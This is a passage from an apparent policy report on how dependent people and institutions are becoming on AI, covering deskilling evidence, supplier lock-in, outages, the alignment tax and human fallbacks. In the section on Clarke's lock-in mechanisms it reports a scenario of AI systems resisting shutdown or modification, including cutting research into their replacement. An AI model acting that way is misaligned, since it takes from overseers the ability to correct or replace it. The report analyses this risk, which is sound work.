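People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI models have improved greatly since then. METR later tried a similar experiment but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable, partly because many programmers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. This reluctance suggests some dependence, though people may also prefer AI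 because it makes the work more pleasant.

### Whether people lose their skills

The cost of withdrawing AI also depends on whether people can still do the work themselves. If a whole profession lost its skills, its dependence on AI might become very hard to reverse.

The best-known evidence of lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI to mark possible growths on the screen. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 from the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. If AI was the cause, then for every 1,000 patients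 examined without it, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 in whom they would previously have found one.

AI may not have caused the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods, and that the time of year or an existing trend may have affected the results. The difference remained after statistical adjustments, but these can account only for factors the researchers measured. The reviewers found no other study that directly tested whether doctors lose skills in this way.

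*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) tested this more directly. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Polyps include adenomas and other growths, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

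| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they neither gained nor lost much skill overall. Their detection rate looks higher afterwards mainly because the doctors who found the fewest polyps did few of the later examinations. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the difference from the first period almost disappeared.

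For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were an estimated 7 per cent lower after using AI, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish study estimated a 31 per cent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, with a range of 11 to 47 per cent. The Norwegian trial is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

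The two groups of doctors may also have relied on AI to different degrees. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they had little reason to rely on it. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group, so doctors' growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill, especially among the beginners. More patients also had symptoms in the last period.

AI might help beginners learn more or prevent them from learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

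Experiments outside medicine have found that AI can hinder learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish secondary school students a chatbot for maths practice. These students solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly, but in an exam without the chatbot they scored 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those who had AI averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it.

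These experiments concern skills that people never acquired, which could matter more in the long run than experts losing skills they once had. An experienced doctor might regain a skill with practice, but someone who has always had AI may never have learned it.

### What it costs to change supplier

For someone who types questions into a chatbot, changing supplier can be as easy as opening another website. It is harder for a company that has built a model into its own software. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, list what the company may have to redo, including its working procedures, its written instructions, the software that uses the model's output and any extra training it has given the model.

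Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add that an application may rely on the quirks of a particular model. A rival's equally capable model may not be a drop-in substitute, because it could format its answers differently or refuse different requests. Suppliers can also make switching harder by bundling their models with tools for building and running applications.

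Suppose switching to a rival AI supplier would cost a company £120,000 in engineers' time and testing, and the company expects to use the system for another two years. It would gain by switching only if the rival saved it more than £5,000 a month. Its current supplier can therefore charge up to £5,000 a month more than the rival without losing the company's business.

Burnat and Davidson argue that a customer in this position also has less power to make its supplier fix faults. In their model, a customer that can prove harm recovers a share of its losses equal to

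δ ÷ (1 + s)

where δ is the share it would recover if leaving were free and s is the cost of switching. A customer that expects to recover little spends less on looking for faults, so the supplier has less reason to prevent them. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 27 per cent when s is 1 and 37 per cent when s is 9. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from real contracts.

AI may also reduce dependence on other software companies. A business that rents its accounting software could use AI to write its own version. However, Klotz (2026) points out in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that the business would then depend on an outside AI supplier to help maintain that software. It could switch AI suppliers fairly easily if several models could work on the code, but might struggle to maintain the software with no AI at all.

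### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They first reported that the Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians' use of tools that disguise a person's location also rose, so many of them may have gone back to ChatGPT.

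A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, found instead that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The original 50 per cent fall is therefore weak evidence that programmers depended on ChatGPT.

The ban tested dependence on one supplier, although ChatGPT had few rivals of similar quality at the time. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, so few companies would have reorganised their work around it. A similar ban today could have a much larger effect on programmers, but they would also have more models to choose from.

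### Withdrawals in 2026

In February 2026 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department had six months to remove the models, which suggests that officials expected some systems to be hard to change.

For simpler uses, the switch could be quick. Reuters reported in early March that the State Department was moving its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The department evidently did not depend much on Anthropic for this service. But GPT-4.1 was almost a year old, so the department's staff may have had to accept a less capable model. A federal judge temporarily blocked the president's order later that month, so the episode is a poor test of how difficult a complete switch would be.

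OpenAI gave more notice when it decided to withdraw its models from Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. It announced the decision on 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. This was another test of dependence on one supplier, but a fairly easy one, because users had 11 weeks to try the other companies' models available in Cursor.

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed some users how much they depended on the most capable models, because they had to fall back on a weaker one. Users who could find an equally good model elsewhere only had to change supplier.

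### Outages

Outages remove AI without warning, but usually only for a few hours. The accounting researchers Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that people traded fewer shares during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Some investors apparently waited rather than read the news themselves or use another chatbot. Outages this short show which tasks people will put off, but not how they would manage if the service never came back.

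Other suppliers may also fail when people need them as a fallback. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT stopped working for several hours, and two rivals, Claude and Perplexity, had problems the same morning. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded them, although the companies did not confirm this. If so, the rivals were good substitutes for any one user but lacked the capacity to serve everyone who switched.

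Rival suppliers can also depend on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

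## Whether deep dependence on AI could be reversed

People can wait out an outage because they expect the service to come back. Giving up a harmful AI system permanently would be harder, and some researchers think a society could come to depend on AI so heavily that it could never stop using it. Clarke (2020) set out how this might happen in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, which examines Christiano's scenario of AI systems that pursue measurable targets and make more and more decisions. Clarke thought Christiano had left it unclear why people could not simply take those decisions back.

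### Five mechanisms

Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could prevent or delay a reversal:

- Short-term incentives punish whoever stops first. A police chief who gives up a biased crime-prediction program may see reported crime rise and miss a promotion.
- Companies that profit from the systems lobby against limits on them, which Clarke calls regulatory capture. Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, when regulators were considering new rules.
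- People honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the systems improve whatever people measure. Critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.
- People lose the skills and organisations they would need to manage without the systems.
- The systems themselves oppose attempts to switch them off or change them, because this would lower their scores on the goals they pursue.

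Clarke expects narrow systems to resist only in small ways. A police system that minimises the day's complaints might give better protection to people who never complain, but it would not run a long campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless. A more general system might do that, or cut the funding for research into its replacement.

Clarke is inconsistent about which mechanisms could make the situation permanent. The summary includes both dependency and opposition, but the later discussion treats dependency as a source of delay and expense, and attributes permanence to opposition. If the later version is right, a society could still escape from AI systems that did not resist, provided it accepted the delay and expense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Clarke's post that dependency and opposition were the main reasons he expected people to get stuck, and that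 the other three mechanisms mattered less.

### Electricity and other precedents

To show how dependency works, Clarke imagines a study that finds using electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. Clarke expects researchers would look for ways to modify the grid and others would try to discredit the study, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. Doing so would destabilise society and make wars more likely. Even if giving up electricity were the best choice on balance, the other mechanisms might still prevent it.

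This is plausible, but modifying the grid might be enough. Societies made steam boilers and car exhausts safer without giving up steam or cars. The thought experiment is most worrying if the harm comes from electricity itself, or from AI itself rather than one faulty model.

Clarke also looked for the mechanisms in history. The table shows what Clarke found in three cases, and adds CFCs and leaded petrol.

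| Case | Short-term incentives | Lobbying | Honest disagreement | Dependency | Opposition from the new power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not counted | No |
| The adoption of farming | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| The colonisation of New Zealand | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | On cooling, not on CFCs | No |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes | Yes | On octane, not on lead | No |

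Clarke leaves dependency out of the climate case because the irreversibility of climate change comes from the physics of the atmosphere. But power stations, cars and boilers that need fossil fuels have also delayed the response to climate change, so it is better evidence for dependency than Clarke allows.

Farming may have made most people's lives worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and poorer diets, though Clarke notes that this is disputed. Farming communities grew larger than their neighbours and displaced them. Their descendants could not easily return to hunting and gathering, because they had lost some of the skills and there were too many of them to feed that way. Returning to the old methods might be similarly hard for an economy that had grown with the help of AI, because those methods would not support everything built since.

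In New Zealand, each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for British guns, since tribes without guns were vulnerable to those that had them. Trade also made the Māori better off at first. By the time British settlers turned to confiscation and war, they were too powerful to remove. Clarke considers this a fairly close analogy to AI, but the settlers were people with their own aims, and it is uncertain whether AI systems would behave similarly.

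Clarke suggested that future work look for cases in which the mechanisms did not lead to lock-in, and CFCs and leaded petrol are two. Producers of both had money to lose, lobbied against limits and could point to real scientific uncertainty. They delayed binding international limits on CFCs for 13 years after the first warning and kept lead in most American petrol for half a century, but they did not make either product permanent. This fits Shah's view that the first three mechanisms matter less. However, neither case tests the other two mechanisms, because users could keep their refrigerators and cars, and neither chemical could resist its own removal.

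### The cost of going back to human work

The cost-share formula used earlier for refrigerants, s(p − 1), gives a rough estimate of how much a company's costs would rise if it gave up AI. Here s is the share of the company's costs that it spends on AI, and p is the cost of having people do the same work divided by the cost of the AI. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| | People cost 3 times as much | People cost 10 times as much |
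|---|---|---|
| AI is 2% of costs | 4% | 18% |
| AI is 20% of costs | 40% | 180% |

A company that spends 2 per cent of its budget on AI, and could hire people to do the same work for three times as much, could give up AI fairly easily. If it later spends 20 per cent on AI and people cost ten times as much, giving up AI would nearly triple its costs. Few customers would pay the higher prices, so the company would probably shrink or close.

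The ratio p can rise because AI has become cheaper, even if people are no worse at the work. Suppose a company has costs of £100, including £2 for AI, and people could do the AI's work for £6, so p is 3. Without AI, its costs would be £104, an increase of 4 per cent. If the price of AI halves, p rises to 6 and the formula gives an increase of about 5 per cent, but the company's costs without AI would still be £104. Its position without AI would be worse only if the human work became more expensive or less reliable.

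That could happen if people lose skills. CFC substitutes became cheaper and better once rules gave companies a reason to work on them. For many uses of AI, though, the fallback is human skill, which may decay when people stop using it, so p would rise while s was growing. The studies of colonoscopy disagree about how much skill experienced doctors lose, but a fallback can also disappear because nobody new learns the work. Clarke expects societies that rely on AI doctors and lawyers to save money by closing most medical and law schools. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that this could begin before AI can do the job, since students and employers will not invest in skills they expect to become worthless.

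Suppose a profession has 100,000 members with 40-year careers, and each year 2,500 retire and 2,500 join. If training stops for 20 years, 50,000 members remain. If the schools then reopen at their old size, new members will at first only replace those who retire, and the profession will need 40 years to return to 100,000. With schools twice the size, it could recover in 20 years. In practice recovery could take longer, because training takes time and there might be few teachers left.

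Language models could weaken more skills at once than earlier machines did. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that people may lose connected abilities such as reasoning, writing and judgement, and *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people who leave decisions to AI may lose the ability to make them. Equipment may also lack manual controls. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the examples of vehicles without steering wheels and industrial control systems that people cannot operate. Even a skilled operator could do little at a plant with such a system until engineers had rebuilt the plant.

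The formula also works only if a company can hire as many people as it needs. One company probably could, but if every company gave up AI at once, there might not be enough trained people at any wage. The loss would then depend on how much work companies could do without, just as Germany's loss depended on how much gas it could do without when it lost Russian supplies.

### A model of how delegation spreads

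People may also rely on AI more than is good for them because everyone around them does. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes five ways of using AI, from questioning everything it produces to accepting it by default. People move between them according to how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. For people who accept its output by default, the benefit is

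U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A) ÷ C_A + r × n_A

where n_A is the number of people who delegate in this way, P_A is the quality of the results, C_A is the effort each person puts in, and r is the extra benefit from doing the same as one more person. The last term comes from the economist Brian Arthur's work on why inferior technologies can win. Hila assumes that P_A falls as n_A rises, because errors spread unnoticed and people get worse at spotting them. The text also says that quality may improve until adoption reaches a threshold, but the equation that accompanies it has quality falling from the start.

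The equation covers only people who delegate, so an example needs a second formula for those who check the AI's work. Suppose 100 people choose between delegating and checking, and r is 0.03 for both groups. Delegated work takes one hour, and its quality falls steadily from 10 when nobody else delegates to 4 when everyone does. Checked work takes two hours and always has a quality of 12.

| People who delegate | Benefit of delegating | Benefit of checking |
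|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 7 | 6 |

Each person gains by delegating, whatever the others do. So everyone delegates and gets a benefit of 7, although each would have got 9 if everyone had kept checking. Hila calls this a prisoner's dilemma and the result "sociotechnical lock-in".

With these numbers, the lock-in would be easy to undo. An employer could make checking the better choice again by imposing a penalty of slightly more than 1 on unchecked work. Hila likewise expects that institutions could prevent the problem by requiring people to verify their work and say where it came from. But if years of delegating had halved the quality of people's checking, from 12 to 6, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Coordination would also no longer be enough, because even if everybody went back to checking together, they would each have a benefit of 6 instead of 7 until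 they had relearned the skill.

The result depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured. If r were zero, delegating would stop being worthwhile once about 67 people did it, and the rest would keep checking. Hila considers a similar mixture of delegating and checking plausible because some people care more about accuracy or understanding than speed. The model therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not how likely it is. It also includes only the benefit to users. If their errors mostly harmed strangers, people could delegate too much even if r were zero.

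### When institutions no longer need people

Even if people could afford to reverse their dependence on AI, they might lack the power to do it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because both depend on people. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Workers can strike, shoppers can boycott a company, and governments need taxpayers.

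If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force and households might have less to spend. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and governments that insisted on keeping people involved would fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without any AI system seizing power. At first people might grow richer while losing influence. In the extreme case they might struggle to afford land and energy because AI systems could use both more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

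Governments funded largely by oil depend less on taxing their citizens, so they offer a partial test of whether a state that needs its people less will still serve them. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so established institutions can survive when a government has one less reason to serve people. Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, though, so its example cannot show what would happen in a state that hardly needed them.

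An organisation may also have the legal right to switch a system off, and physical access to it, yet be unable to do so in practice because it has no other way to provide an essential service (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists six things that affect whether people can intervene. People need to be able to find the source of the problem, see what it is doing and isolate the system, and they need the authority to act. It also matters how much depends on the system and whether there is an independent fallback. Extra copies of a system can keep a service running, but they do not help if every copy has the same fault.

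This is a useful checklist, but Sienicki and Sienicki give no way to measure or combine the six factors. They also say organisations can avoid the problem if they keep expertise and test their fallbacks.

A society may also lose AI without choosing to. In *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that service failures or conflicts between countries could suddenly expose how much people had come to rely on AI. They believe this dependence is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations. Some programmers are probably becoming dependent on AI, but most businesses that use it still use it for only a few tasks.

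### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they expect people to stay in control of it. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

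Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They think companies will want this supervision because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and that regulators can deal with the exceptions.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes adoption in most businesses better than it does in software. The 2025 paper said AI's effect on real software engineering was probably modest, but by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. The paper accepts that regulation would be harder if adoption in important tasks became very fast. It also leaves out military AI, where governments may feel the most pressure to keep up with their rivals.

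Slow adoption does not prevent deep dependence either. American factories took about 45 years to get 80 per cent of their power from electric motors, and by then they could not easily have gone back. A slow change gives people more time to notice a problem, but meanwhile workers retire, owners rebuild their factories and people forget the old methods. Clarke was unsure whether speed would help, because a sudden harm is more likely to alarm people into acting but leaves them less time to act.

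The argument about control is stronger, but it depends on the kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people know whom to blame, and companies with poor safety records have lost business. Social media's harms are much harder to trace, and neither the market nor regulators did much about them. A diffuse harm from AI would be more like those of social media. Regulation can also take a long time. In another of their examples, it ended a race to cut corners on steamboats, but an effective boiler law came 28 years after the first bill.

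Supervision also depends on the quality of the supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person has to approve every decision, the approval tends to become a formality or the company loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which can keep people in control without constant attention. But auditors still need to understand the work, and a cut-off is of limited use in a hospital that has no other way to treat its patients.

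### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe one loss of influence leading to another but leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that might interrupt the process. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

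Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. If some countries kept more human skill than others, they could help rebuild it elsewhere.

This is a good reason to doubt that any decline would be smooth, but it does not show that people would succeed in reversing it. The early protests against machines had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes and boycotts will lose their force as employers come to need fewer workers and customers. If this is right, resistance is most likely to work early, when the harm may still be hard to see.

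Jedlička also writes that companies, suppliers and workers whose income depends on AI could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc to defend it, which would make reversal harder. They would be incumbents, like the coal companies and their workers, but there could be far more of them.

### Whether a few producers make AI more like CFCs

In 2024 Tom Dlal's post on the Effective Altruism Forum celebrating the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol started a disagreement about whether the treaty offers hope for AI. One commenter called ozone depletion exceptionally easy to solve, because a few plants made CFCs and substitutes were easy to adopt. Another replied that AI was also concentrated, because only a handful of companies, all in the same country, made the most capable models. This commenter thought governments could therefore pause them for a while fairly easily, but did not say that they should.

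The reply is partly right, since a rule for a few companies is easier to write and enforce than a rule for thousands. But Jedlička describes China's large investment in AI and the release of models by companies such as Meta and DeepSeek for anyone to download. A government cannot easily recall copies of a model that people already have, the way it can stop a factory from producing more CFCs.

A pause in developing new models would also take little away from users, who could keep the models they had. Withdrawing models already in use would test users' dependence, and in that case the number of producers matters less than whether users have a substitute. Five companies dominated CFC production, but that would have done little to help people with refrigerators if nothing else could have cooled their food.

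DuPont could accept the end of CFCs because it sold many other chemicals and expected to sell the replacements. An AI company that had to withdraw one faulty model could offer its customers another. If AI companies had to stop selling AI altogether, Google could fall back on advertising, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost nothing left to sell and would have as much reason to fight as a coal company.

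## Ways to lower the cost of withdrawing an AI system

An AI company that has to withdraw a faulty model can offer its customers another, but they may still get much less work done if the replacement is much worse. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example employs 15 people, who process 1,000 claims a day with one of the best AI models. If that model were withdrawn, the insurer could use a weaker one and hire more people, at £40,000 a year each, to process the same number of claims. These figures are invented and leave out the price of the software.

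| Replacement | Claims a day with 15 staff | Extra staff needed | Extra wages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safer model | 950 | 1 | £40,000 |
| An older model | 800 | 4 | £160,000 |
| A narrow AI tool that only reads claim forms | 600 | 10 | £400,000 |
| Ordinary software that settles 200 simple claims by fixed rules | 500 | 25 | £1,000,000 |
| People alone | 300 | 35 | £1,400,000 |

A safer model is the cheapest replacement here, but it helps only if one exists and does not share the fault. An older model works if the fault is new and the supplier still runs the old version, though running it ties up computers that could serve a newer one. A narrow tool suits a well-defined task, but the insurer might need several to replace one general model. Ordinary software does the same thing every time, but it can handle only claims whose rules people can write down, so unusual claims still need a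 person. People can handle almost any claim if the insurer can find them, train them and give them records they can read. Hiring 35 could take months, and meanwhile the insurer would have to decide which claims could wait.

### The price of a safer model

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of an AI system that reliably does what its users intend, compared with one that does not. It is the safer model's price premium. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the performance part as

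tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

The answer depends on the test. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores for two small models with an alignment method switched off and at a high setting.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Tax | Qwen2.5 7B | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 57.0 → 54.7 | 2.3 | 82.2 → 65.5 | 16.7 |
| General knowledge | 59.8 → 60.0 | −0.2 | 71.4 → 69.3 | 2.1 |
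| Avoiding common falsehoods | 54.3 → 61.1 | −6.8 | 56.4 → 61.1 | −4.7 |

A business that used the Qwen model for arithmetic would lose a fifth of its correct answers, while one that used it to answer the public's questions might be better off. The training method matters too. Safety training can make a model give nearly the same answer every time, which hides its uncertainty from anyone who repeats a question to check the answer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found this problem on 4 per cent of questions with one training recipe and 0.5 per cent with another.

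Researchers disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the available remedies reduce the loss of performance, but that a small loss remains. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, but adds that developers also spend resources on finding faults and checking the fixes. In its experiments, testing took 45 to 71 per cent of the computing time for all but the smallest models.

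Even if a safer model is substantially more expensive, switching to it could add little compared with the cost of going back to human work. If a company spends 20 per cent of its budget on AI, and a safer model costs 25 per cent more for the same work, the cost-share formula gives a 5 per cent increase in the company's total costs. Replacing the AI with people at three times the price would add 40 per cent. But a company whose rivals keep the cheaper model may not be able to afford even the 5 per cent. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) advises researchers to design safety methods that are simple to add and reduce performance only slightly, because developers are more likely to use them.

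### Scientist AI as a substitute

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer kind of AI called Scientist AI. Leading companies are building agents, which take actions to achieve goals, whereas a Scientist AI would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true and explain why. It could assist researchers, check the actions an agent proposes, and help build more capable systems safely. Yoshua Bengio, the paper's lead author, now runs research at LawZero, a non-profit developing the idea.

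Bengio and colleagues hope that governments will find it easier to agree on rules for the most dangerous AI if people can get many of its benefits more safely. This is the argument about substitutes from the start of this report, applied to AI.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains in more technical detail how the system should work. Developers would first label most written sources as claims. If a company says on its website that its drug cures 90 per cent of patients, the system would record that the company said so, not that the drug works. Developers would then train a predictor to estimate probabilities from these records, and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. Separate code would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount.

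The safety argument is that a serious hidden plan would need many answers to be wrong in a coordinated way, and that nothing in the training encourages this. Suppose a plan needs ten answers to understate a danger, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so. The chance that all ten do is 1 in 10 billion if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if they share a single cause. The paper's proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not favour them. It does not assume independence in this simple form.

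LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right about the predictor, customers could still face an alignment tax, because the system may withhold useful answers and many customers want an agent that will book flights or repair software. Developers could add code that lets a Scientist AI act, but the 2026 safety argument does not cover the resulting agent. It also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Somebody could ask the predictor how to reach a harmful goal, carry out its advice, report the result and ask again, which would turn it into an unguarded agent.

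The most immediate objection to Scientist AI is that nobody can buy it. The 2026 paper lists what the labelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and test the core components at scale. Scientist AI is at an earlier stage than the CFC substitutes were in 1986, when companies already had the molecules. It may be useful sooner as a check on existing agents, because customers could add it without replacing the agent, much as drivers kept their cars and added a catalytic converter.

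### Keeping a human fallback

Whatever replaces a withdrawn model, people will probably have to do some of its work, at least for a while. Airlines have faced this problem for decades because autopilots do most of the flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration advised American airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. An insurer's drills should therefore have staff judge difficult claims as well as fill in forms by hand.

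Written procedures are not enough either. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) studied 76 safety incidents that American health workers reported from periods when electronic patient records were unavailable. In 46 per cent of them, the hospital had no procedure or staff had not followed it. Staff had carried out the procedure successfully in only 28 per cent. Because people chose which incidents to report, these figures suggest that a written procedure can fail when it is needed, but they do not show how often this happens in general.

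If the insurer's staff practised working without AI for one day a month, they would process 8,400 fewer claims a year, or 3.4 per cent of the total. Suppose this kept their unaided output at 300 claims a day instead of letting it fall to 100. They would then process 25,000 more claims during a six-month withdrawal, or 125 working days. An insurer that cared only about its output would need to expect such a withdrawal about every three years to make monthly practice worthwhile. Two practice days a year would reduce output by only 1,400 claims, so a withdrawal every 18 years would justify them if they were enough to keep unaided output at 300 claims a day.

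A hospital has more reason to practise, because patients also suffer if it cannot cope. American health-record rules already require hospitals to plan for emergencies in which their systems fail. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave the technology suppliers that support their critical work, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. A plan for leaving one supplier may still assume that another can take over, which a drill for losing AI altogether would have to rule out.

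### Making it easier to change supplier

A company can prepare for losing a supplier by keeping its instructions, records and test cases in a form that other models can use, and by sending some of its work to a second supplier year-round. This costs money, but it reveals problems before an emergency. It gives less protection if both suppliers depend on the same model or on shared infrastructure such as Cloudflare.

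The European Union's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), now makes some of this easier by giving cloud customers a right to switch providers. Under the text reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, a provider must not obstruct customers from moving their exportable data to a competitor or to their own computers. Customers need to give no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within a further 30 days, according to PYMNTS. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, in *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*, adds that the rules bind foreign companies with European customers and that switching charges will be illegal from 12 January 2027.

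The Data Act covers services that give customers on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources, according to the definition quoted by Mondaq. An AI model that a company rents over the internet probably fits this definition, although the Act was not written with AI models in mind. But when switching suppliers, the customer can take only its own data, not the supplier's model, and a rival's model may respond differently to the same instructions.

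The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in July 2026 that officials had still not clarified whether a customer could end a fixed-term contract early or only move its data. Providers may charge penalties for early termination. Proposed amendments would exempt many custom-made services under contracts signed before 12 September 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

### Choosing systems that are easy to correct

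Collingridge responded to his own dilemma by recommending technologies that people could correct later, since they could not foresee every harm. In *The Social Control of Technology*, he advised decision-makers to prefer options that reveal mistakes early, do limited damage in the meantime, and are quick and cheap to change. He later identified features that make a technology inflexible, including large units, long construction times, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure.

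Suppose a hospital can add AI to its existing record system, or buy a new system that works with only one company's model. The first option costs £100,000 a year more to run, but undoing it would cost £500,000 rather than £3 million. Over five years, it costs an extra £500,000 and would save £2.5 million if the hospital had to withdraw the AI. It is the better choice if the chance of a withdrawal in that time is more than 20 per cent.

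The chance is hard to estimate, and a hospital that chooses flexibility may pay for it for years without needing it. Collingridge's advice is also harder for a whole society to follow than for one buyer. Even if each hospital kept its own system flexible, medical schools might stop teaching a skill because no single hospital had to pay to preserve it.

### A modest rule that developers can meet

The Montreal Protocol first required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and patents on substitutes more than doubled. A similar rule for AI might start with a safety standard that the best developers can already meet, then tighten it on a fixed timetable. Developers would then expect a market for safer models and have a reason to reduce the alignment tax.

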